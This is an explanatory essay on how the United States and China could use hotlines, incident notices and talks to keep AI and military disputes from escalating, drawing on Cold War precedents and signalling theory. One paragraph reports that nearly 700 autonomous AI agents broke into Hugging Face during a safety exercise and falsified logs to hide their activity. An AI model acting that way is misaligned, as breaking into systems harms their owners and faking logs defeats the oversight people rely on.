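# How the United States and China can keep technology disputes from escalating: confidence-building measures and the record of past talks

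## What are confidence-building measures, and why would a rival believe them?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that makes a state's actions or intentions easier for a rival to understand, without limiting the state's weapons or capabilities. Two states may agree on a CBM, or one may take it alone. Examples include a telephone line between two defence ministries and advance notice of a missile test. Governments developed such measures during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both feared an unintended war.

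The United States and China now have a similar problem with newer technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents (the incident channel) and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits (the AI Dialogue), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because President Trump prefers that name for AI. Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its work to a competitor. CBMs suit rivals who both want to win the race but do not want a war over a software fault, because they do not require either side to slow down.

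The United States and China do not have to trust each other for confidence-building measures (CBMs) to work. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) distinguishes measures that build trust, which often take sustained political investment, from measures that build confidence, which can work even where trust is low. The UN's 1988 guidelines, summarised in Global Partners Digital's (2019) guide to CBMs for cyberspace, set states the more ambitious goal of also using CBMs to enhance trust, by reducing and eventually removing the causes of misunderstanding and miscalculation.

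CBMs are closely related to arms limits, verification and crisis bargaining, but differ from each. An arms limit caps what a state may have or do, as when a treaty allows each side a fixed number of long-range missiles. Verification lets one side check for itself that the other is keeping a promise, for instance by sending inspectors to count those missiles. Crisis bargaining is the exchange of threats and concessions once a dispute has broken out, as when a government mobilises troops to make a rival drop a demand. A CBM for missiles would be a day's notice before each test. The state giving notice may still test what it likes, nobody inspects the missile, and the state demands nothing in return.

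Official usage is broader than this. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, a catalogue for governments designing their own measures, lists hotlines, liaison officers and calendars of exercises, but also verification missions and restrictions on the number of weapons in use. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, follows a similarly broad scheme by Marie-France Desjardins, which includes inspections and limits on military readiness. The narrow sense is more useful for technology disputes. A government that would refuse any cap on its AI systems may well accept a named contact in the other capital, and using the same term for both makes it unclear what the government has agreed to.

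### How a technology dispute escalates

CBMs are mainly meant to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side mistakes the other's act for an attack or a threat. New technology makes such mistakes more likely. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argue in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that until states have seen a new military technology in combat, they can hardly be certain how it changes the implicit rules of warfare.

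A crisis can start when the victim of an accident mistakes it for an attack. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A reported incident makes this example more plausible. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, its investigators would have found an intrusion by American software and falsified logs, which is roughly what they would expect from an American intelligence service.

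This error is easy to make with cyber incidents. The think tank interface notes that it is difficult to trace an incident to whoever caused it, and that attackers may pose as someone else in false-flag operations. Horowitz adds that with software, it is hard for an innocent party to signal that an accident really was one. In a nuclear case from 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it to his superiors as a malfunction.

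A dispute can also grow when one side mistakes a defensive step for an offensive one. Suppose a navy places sensors, linked by machine learning, in the narrow waters that a rival's nuclear-armed submarines must pass through. Its admirals may think of this as keeping watch. But those submarines are part of the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the rival thinks it is losing that ability, it may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work well, given the number of sensors required and the physics of communicating under water. But the danger depends on what the rival believes, and it may overestimate what the sensors can do.

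The steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel less safe, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give Taiwan as a current example. Most Americans saw the visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. When China's then defence minister said that his country would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, the American side saw an escalation, while the Chinese side maintained that he had only restated the status quo.

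Retaliation by one country can prompt further retaliation by the other. In 2025 China answered US tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions in kind. China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the same article, an economist at the bank Natixis says China needs to stop a "spiral" of export controls.

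Misreading plays a smaller part in such a spiral, because Beijing understands the chip controls and objects to them. Better information cannot remove a real conflict of interest, so CBMs have less to offer here than after an accident. At most, they can give each side warning of the next step and a place to argue about it.

### When a misreading lasts

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when a misread act starts a lasting quarrel and when it does not.

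In their basic model two states each choose a peaceful or a hostile act. A normal state likes mutual peace best. A bad one always acts with hostility, and neither state knows which kind it faces. Mutual peace is worth 1 to a normal state and mutual hostility 0. A state that strikes a peaceful rival gets *g*, which is less than 1; a peaceful state that suffers a strike loses *l*. If *m* is the probability that the rival is bad, and a normal rival would choose peace, then peace pays only if

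(1 − *m*) − *m* × *l* ≥ (1 − *m*) × *g*, which means *m* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

If, for illustration, *g* is one half and *l* is 1, the limit is one third. If either state thinks the chance that its rival is bad is higher than that, both act with hostility, even when both are normal and would prefer peace.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the states meet repeatedly, taking turns to move first, with a small chance each time that the second state sees a peaceful act as hostile. Suppose state A acts peacefully but state B misreads the act, grows suspicious and makes its next move hostile. If A knows about the misreading, it can attribute B's hostility to the error and keep acting peacefully until B sees one of its acts correctly, and two normal states end up at peace. If A doesn't know, it sees an unprovoked hostile act, grows suspicious too and responds with hostility. B learns nothing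 from this, since even a normal state would now respond that way, so B remains suspicious and the two can stay hostile permanently.

Making errors rarer does not remove the trap. When misreadings are rare, a hostile-looking act is stronger evidence of a hostile state, so each error damages trust more. The model probably overstates how hard recovery is, because its states consider only the present round and never risk a friendly gesture for the sake of later ones. Still, it provides a good argument for letting rivals talk after an incident. A government seldom knows whether its rival blames a border skirmish on a rash lieutenant or on a change of strategy. If it can find out, both sides know about the misreading, and in the model two normal states recover from misreadings they both know about.

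### Four families of measures

*Disclosures*, or transparency measures, give a rival information about forces, policies, tests or systems so it can judge them better. A published military budget is a common example. The United Nations board warns that openness helps less than its early advocates hoped, because states now fight over perceptions and narratives as well as facts.

*Standing channels* are lines of contact that two governments set up in advance, with named offices at both ends, for routine or urgent messages. The planned incident channel would be one, and it will need a notification threshold, an agreed level of seriousness at which one side must tell the other about an event. The American military and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have their own channels, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications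 between them.

The *setting of expectations* covers what governments lead each other and their publics to think talks will achieve. Governments do much of this in readouts, in which each publishes its own summary of a meeting. It also includes linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. China might, for example, hold back on AI safety talks until Washington relaxes its chip controls.

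*Personnel arrangements* determine who takes part in talks. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. In its discussion of nuclear risk, the UN board lists this "human factor" alongside transparency and crisis communication, and regards Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks as important complements to formal diplomacy.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

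All four families of measures face the objection that a government planning to deceive its rival can also publish a policy, answer the telephone and send a friendly delegation. Why should the rival believe any of it?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asked why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, when a believable answer might have prevented the First World War. He explains why asking fails with a model of two states. State A wants something, such as territory, but does not know how hard state B would fight for it. Before A moves, B may announce which of its interests are vital, and B gives up nothing by doing so. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would do best to sound determined whether or not it was. A knows this, so it would learn nothing from the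 announcement. In the model, A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

Economists call such costless statements cheap talk. A costly signal, by contrast, is a message or act that a rival believes because a deceiver would lose too much by sending it. For a state that wants to show resolve, Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making promises that voters will punish it for breaking. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) later sorted such costs into two kinds. A leader can sink costs by bearing them up front, as with a mobilisation, or tie hands by arranging to bear them later if the promise turns out false.

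After an accident, a state needs to show that it meant no harm, and mobilising troops would hardly do that. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The signal has to expose the sender to a loss that a trustworthy state would accept in return for a better relationship and an untrustworthy one would not. Halting its own AI agents and handing over their activity records may be such a signal, because a state in the middle of an attack would give away the operation by doing so.

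Scholars still disagree about how much cheap talk can reveal. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a threatened state that can seek new allies or arm, as well as stand firm or back down. Under those conditions, an adversary's cheap talk does affect how the state sees the adversary's intentions. Fearon himself allows that cheap talk matters in some kinds of bargaining, and that states can build a reputation if they deal with each other often enough in similar situations. Reputation matters for a standing channel, which two governments would use for years. A single notice through a new channel is closer to Fearon's original case, because the attacker and the innocent party both want the victim to believe the incident was an accident.

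Experiments broadly support the theory. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested Fearon's two kinds of cost and added two more, those that a state incurs in instalments and those that it can later reduce. He found that all four improved credibility when they were high.

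Costly signals do not always persuade the people who most need reassurance. *Price of Peace (2020)* used two survey experiments with members of the American public to study reactions to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. Officials, not the public, decide how to respond to a cyberattack, and they may reason differently. But they answer to the public, and a signal that convinces only people who were already calm will do little to help a president under pressure to retaliate.

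### A worked example

Suppose a cyber incident shuts down a hospital network. The numbers in this example are invented. The victim state traces the intrusion to software from a rival country and thinks there is a 40% chance the rival acted on purpose. The two governments have a channel for reporting incidents. After an accident, the rival sends a prompt technical notice 80% of the time. Otherwise it is slow, embarrassed or not yet aware of the accident. After a deliberate attack, it sends a false notice 20% of the time.

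Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, tells the victim what to make of a notice:

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56, or about 14%.

And if no notice comes:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%.

It may be easier to picture a hundred such incidents.

| | Notice | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 48 | 12 | 60 |
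| Attacks | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Share that are attacks | 14% | 73% | 40% |

The notice reassures the victim only because the innocent send one four times as often as the guilty. If attackers also sent false notices 80% of the time, the probability that a sender is guilty would be 0.32 / 0.80, or 40%, the same as before the notice arrived. This is an example of what Fearon calls cheap talk. Attackers have good reason to copy the innocent, so a channel helps only if lying through it would hurt the sender or if the victim can check what it hears.

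Technical detail can help make a notice believable. If a notice includes when the faulty software started, which addresses it used and how to stop it, the victim can check those details against its own records. An attacker who invents them risks exposure within hours, and giving true ones would spoil the attack. If requiring such details cuts false notices from 20% to 5%, suspicion after a notice falls from 14% to 4%. A bare assurance that the incident was a mistake has no such effect.

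People who start with different beliefs will also reach different conclusions from the same notice. An adviser who began at 80% would come down only to 50% after reading it. Such differences are not irrational, and they mean that a notice may reassure the foreign ministry but not the security services.

Setting up a channel makes silence more suspicious. Before the channel exists, the victim learns little from hearing nothing, because the rival has no agreed way to send word. Once it exists, the victim will wonder why the rival hasn't used it. Whether that does good or harm depends on how readily the victim retaliates. A government that retaliates whenever its suspicion passes 30% would do so after all sixty accidents if there were no channel. With a channel, it would retaliate only after the twelve for which no notice came. A more patient government, which waits until its suspicion passes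 50%, would not retaliate after any of the sixty without a channel, but would retaliate after those twelve with one. For a state that faces a patient rival, setting up a channel and then failing to answer for an accident can be worse than never having had one.

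## What did the United States and the Soviet Union set up, and did it work?

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders, rules for warships that meet at sea, a commission for complaints about arms treaties, and a pair of offices for exchanging notices of missile launches. They also agreed to report nuclear accidents. The results were uneven. The two navies mostly kept to their rules through some of the worst years of the Cold War, but a complaint about one radar station took six years to settle.

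### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. HISTORY.com's *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow* (2009) describes delays in the messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had no quick way to reach each other. The United States took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Khrushchev offered terms. Before Kennedy had answered it, a harsher message arrived with a new demand, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or had lost control of events in Moscow.

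White House advisers thought faster communications could have averted or at least shortened the Cuban missile crisis, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and said he hoped broader agreements would follow.

The hotline nicknamed the "red phone" carried text instead of speech, which people might misinterpret. Each leader wrote in their own language, and the two sides exchanged teleprinters so that each could print the other's alphabet. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the original equipment as a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit. Satellite links agreed in 1971 began working in January 1978, according to *Hotline*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists.

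The leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel called an error. The American fleet sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Soviet vessels were following the fleet and could see where the aircraft went, which made the message more credible because a lie would soon have been exposed. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, so the hotline sped up threats as well as reassurances.

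### Notices of accidents, launches and hacking

In September 1971 the two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. It requires each to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The same duty applies when warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference. This is an early example of a notification threshold, and the threshold is high. The state that had the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report, even though that state has the most to lose from admitting it.

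The two sides did not begin to work out how to send these notices faster until early 1975, according to a document in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, with staff on duty around the clock and a direct link for written notices. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. A May 1988 agreement requires each side to announce every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko says that with this notice, crews at early-warning stations know what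 they are looking at, so they track the missile and are less likely to take it for an attack.

Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying the Russian government, but the message never got to the operators. They reported a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before the rocket fell into the sea. A better line between the capitals would not have prevented this, because the failure was inside the Russian government.

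In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the arrangement to cyber incidents. Their governments' computer emergency teams were to exchange technical information about malicious software. The risk reduction centres would carry urgent questions about cyber incidents that affected national security, which saved the two governments from building and staffing a new channel for them. A separate secure voice line would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council.

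Washington used that link on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. It told Moscow that it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and warned that interference would be unacceptable. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day and sent a denial after the vote. The equipment worked, but the two governments had designed the channel for cases in which one side might misread the other, and American intelligence agencies had already concluded that Russia was interfering on purpose. Washington could only send a threat, which would have had the same force through an embassy.

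### Rules for two navies

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet, and its ships and aircraft began to meet American ones around the world. Ships bumped each other, aircraft passed dangerously close, and crews on both sides made threatening moves. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith recalls in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they treated the problem as a practical matter and kept it away from politics. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

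The agreement forbids ships to make mock attacks on the other side's vessels, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, according to a summary by FAS. Ships must keep out of each other's formations and use recognised international signals when they manoeuvre near each other. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger shipping or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned mock attacks on non-military ships.

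The agreement's central rule, which Raynova (2016) quotes in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, is to keep "well clear to avoid risk of collision", with no distance given in metres. The Soviet side wanted fixed distances, but the US Navy refused and still does, preferring the general rules of navigation, as the historian Moss explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Radar can measure a fixed distance, which makes a breach easy to prove, but a captain could sail right up to the limit and behave as threateningly as ever.

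Because the rules are this loose, someone has to judge particular cases. The naval attachés in each capital pass on reports of incidents, and the two navies meet once a year to review them. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes a 1983 description of this process by the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman. He said that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. By his account, the Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

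The 1980 review of the agreement nearly fell through. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December. In April the Americans counted eight Soviet violations in about two weeks, most or all of them around one ship, the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy thought about postponing the meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could then call the agreement breached and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the usual lavish hospitality outside the capital. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it visited the Smithsonian museum and a garden centre in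 Virginia.

### Did the agreement make the seas safer?

According to FAS, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. A review published by Air University credits Winkler's book on the subject with showing a dramatic fall in both the number and severity of incidents. Lehman was speaking for one of the two navies and gave no figures. Even a good yearly count would need care, because ships that meet less often have fewer chances to collide, so incidents per encounter would be a better measure.

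The timing also gives reason to doubt that the agreement itself calmed the seas. The navies signed it during détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, at a summit that produced nearly a dozen agreements. The Diplomat's *Preventing Another Hainan Incident* (2014) notes that many of the most useful US-Soviet agreements date from this period, not from the years of greatest danger. Perhaps the friendlier mood produced both the agreement and the calmer seas. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, similarly regard the nuclear treaties of 1987 and 1991 as a result of better relations, not the cause. Governments also signed new international rules against collisions in October 1972, which may have helped.

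The incidents mostly did not return when détente ended, which suggests that détente was not the only reason they had declined. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's dissertation, finds that conduct at sea remained correct and professional "with small exceptions", even though changes in American strategy brought the two fleets into more contact and relations soured over Afghanistan and the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. For a time the agreement provided the only direct contact between the two militaries, and officers used the meetings to raise other concerns. Lehman made his favourable remarks of 1983 and 1985 while relations were poor.

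In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. Relations were improving at the time, and the two countries' leaders had signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles two months earlier. The American ships had sailed close to Crimea to assert a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed. As Air University points out, the agreement covered only the high seas, where the two navies had mostly behaved correctly even when relations were bad. This contrast is some of the best evidence that the rules mattered, though it is not quite a fair test, because the negotiators had left territorial waters out and the ramming enforced a claim that Moscow took seriously.

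The agreement seems to have worked best against bravado and careless seamanship, which neither government wanted. It has done less when a government uses a close approach to send a message. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, but they may have only seconds to judge it. Moss therefore suggests that it may be time to set fixed distances. The two navies were still meeting for their reviews in Newport in 2017 and, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), in Moscow a year later.

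### A private place for complaints

In May 1972 the two governments also signed their first limits on nuclear forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each side would use its own satellites and sensors to check the other's compliance, but satellite images of a new hole in the ground cannot always show what it is for.

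The Standing Consultative Commission was set up to answer such questions. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. They could discuss "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about unusual activity without accusing the other of cheating. On the American side, intelligence analysts flagged the activity, a working group from several agencies studied it, and the president decided whether to raise it. The commissioners could publish their proceedings only if both agreed.

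The current and former American commissioners discussed the cases so far at a 1979 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which was later declassified. In 1973 the United States had noticed new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. Soviet officials replied that they were launch-control posts. After collecting more intelligence, the United States accepted this explanation and closed the matter in 1977. It also suspected that the Soviet military had used an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles, which could have been a first step towards a forbidden defence system. The Soviet Union denied any breach, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

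The Soviet Union also complained that American crews were blocking its satellites' view of missile silos by covering them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet during refits. The United States said the shelters were there to keep out the weather. It cut them to about half the size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979, but insisted throughout that it had done nothing wrong. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted, before the Americans had asked, that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed not to begin sea trials of any more submarines with replacement missiles until they had caught up, and they kept to this.

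In several of these cases a government changed its behaviour without admitting wrongdoing, which would have been harder in public. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguous cases before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation. He also advised raising questions early, because delay increases suspicion. Before a special session in 1975, press articles alleged Soviet violations, and Moscow complained about them. The commissioners had an interest in praising their own institution, and the Senate was then considering another arms treaty that would rely on it. But the paper they submitted gives specific outcomes, including some unflattering to the United States.

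The commission could not fix a badly drafted treaty. In 1972 the two sides had failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile. When the Soviet Union deployed a large new missile, the Americans could object but not show a breach. Treaty negotiators had to define the term later.

The commission also failed to settle the best-known complaint. In the early 1980s the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide defence, but this one was deep inland. The Americans raised it in the commission in 1983, and Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar a clear violation but think it had little military value. They add that the charge was useful to the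 Reagan administration, which was defending a missile defence programme that also did not fit the treaty.

Moscow replied with complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf judge that these complaints had some technical merit, and Stefanovich (2020), commenting on their study, thinks the complaints deserved fuller treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that by 1985 many in the Reagan administration wanted to scrap the commission.

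A site visit and a US threat moved the dispute. In 1987 three members of the US Congress inspected the radar. They largely agreed that it would be a poor tool for missile defence, but they confirmed that its position broke the treaty and doubted the Soviet claim that it was for tracking objects in space. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* records that Washington meanwhile told Moscow it would be "impossible" to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. This linkage worked because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted the long-range weapons treaty. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar.

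By Podvig and Woolf's account, the commission still helped both governments understand what the complaint was about, even while they disagreed over whether the treaty had been violated. Podvig and Woolf contrast this with the dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States accused Russia in 2013 of testing a banned cruise missile, but the treaty's own commission did not discuss the matter until late 2016. The United States did not name the missile until late 2017, and it never showed Russia its evidence. Podvig and Woolf think the evidence was probably sound, and they doubt that either government was by then willing to defend the treaty. But the handling of the accusation made things worse, since Russia could say that it did not know what it was supposed to correct. The treaty ended in August 2019.

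### What is left in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Most of the confidence-building measures were set up under separate agreements, so its expiry did not end them.

| Arrangement | Limited weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | No | No expiry date |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | No | No expiry date |
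| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No | Renews automatically |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | No | No expiry date |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Ended in 2019 |
| Launch notices, 1988 | No | No expiry date |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | No | US withdrew in 2020 |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Expired in 2026 |

Measures that require little of a government are easy to keep. Open Skies, a transparency measure that let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, collapsed, but it required far more access than a telephone line does. The Standing Consultative Commission belonged to the ABM Treaty and had no purpose once the treaty ended. An agreement can also remain in force without being used. Winkler wrote after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that strained relations could justify withdrawing from the Incidents at Sea Agreement,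 although its negotiators had such times in mind.

Little has replaced what expired. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep New START's main terms for a while, that Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and that the two were not discussing arms control. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement states a principle but creates no new channel.

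### Would the same conditions hold with China?

The naval agreement worked because both fleets ran the same risks. Soviet ships operated all over the world, so a captain who harassed an American ship might later be harassed himself. By contrast, American ships and aircraft gather intelligence near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones do near America's. Doshi (2020) describes dangerous Chinese interceptions as a deliberate way to deter these missions. If China creates the risk on purpose, it has little reason to agree to reduce it. Doshi also argues that China's position is changing, since its forces now operate globally and have more to lose from accidents far from home. If so, of the conditions that are weak between the United States and China, equal exposure to risk is the most likely to improve.

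The Cold War measures also relied on professionals who understood each other's work and could order their own side to carry out what they had agreed. An admiral who promised in Moscow to end a practice had the authority to end it. China's Communist Party has been reluctant to give its officers that much authority over crises, although Doshi thinks Xi's firmer control of the military may make this easier. The United States has a similar gap with AI, because private companies build and run most of the systems in question.

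Narrow scope may be the hardest condition to reproduce. The American and Soviet navies could exclude disputed coastal waters and still cover most of their encounters. Washington and Beijing disagree about which waters are international, and an article on US-China safety at sea for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that this weakens the basis for any agreement. According to the same article, the US Navy once had a stamp, "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", for papers it meant to discuss at the yearly reviews, but today either side can publish video of a near miss before the attachés have met.

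## What happened to US-China military channels when crises came?

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up telephone lines, yearly talks and rules for encounters between their armed forces. American officials who called Beijing after an accident waited hours or days for an answer, or never got one. In August 2022 China cancelled most of the talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan. The channels have been more useful before anything went wrong. An American general used one in 2020 to calm Chinese fears of an attack, and in 2024 China told Washington in advance about a long-range missile test.

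### The lines, the talks and the rules

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to set up a direct telephone line, which opened the following year. It carries speech, whereas the US line to Moscow began with text. The two leaders first used it in May 1998 to discuss India's nuclear tests.

In January 1998 the two countries' defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It provides for a yearly meeting on safety at sea and in the air, with working groups in between. Under the text, which the Federation of American Scientists (1998) reproduces, the two governments settle any disagreement over its meaning by consultation, and either can withdraw on three months' notice. Unlike the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, the MMCA has no rules on how crews should behave.

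The two governments also disagreed about the law on military activity in a country's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where it controls fishing and seabed resources. Washington holds that foreign militaries may operate freely there, while Beijing objects to surveillance. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the MMCA as one of several American responses to this dispute, alongside diplomatic protests and continued operations in China's zone. So from the beginning, the United States intended to discuss safety while continuing the missions that China wanted to stop.

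In 2008, the two defence ministries added an encrypted line of their own, the defence telephone link. Officials normally arrange calls on it in advance rather than using it for urgent warnings. A 2015 addition covered its use in a crisis.

Presidents Obama and Xi announced two memoranda in November 2014. Under one, each military voluntarily tells the other about major activities, such as new strategy papers, and may invite observers to exercises. The other contains the rules of behaviour that the MMCA lacked, such as making contact by radio, keeping a safe distance and avoiding simulated attacks. It covered ships at first, and the two sides added encounters between aircraft in 2015. The rules are not legally binding, and they apply to the armed forces but not to coastguards, which do much of China's work in disputed waters. The two militaries use the MMCA meetings to review how well crews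 have followed the rules.

### Calls that nobody took

The leaders' line failed its first hard test within a year. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, an explanation China has never fully accepted. Rivals set up hotlines for this kind of accident, but when Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, Jiang did not take the call for a week.

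On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. He telephoned his contacts but could not get through. About twelve hours passed before a Chinese diplomat met him.

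By the time of the collision, the MMCA had been in force for three years, and Washington had complained in December 2000 about close interceptions. The agreement gave the two sides a place to discuss such complaints but no procedure for handling a collision on the day it happened. It was more useful afterwards, when the two militaries held a special meeting on Guam in September 2001 to discuss the collision and their regular annual meeting in Shanghai the following April. The Pentagon described the Shanghai meeting as "professional and cooperative" in a press release reproduced in *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002).

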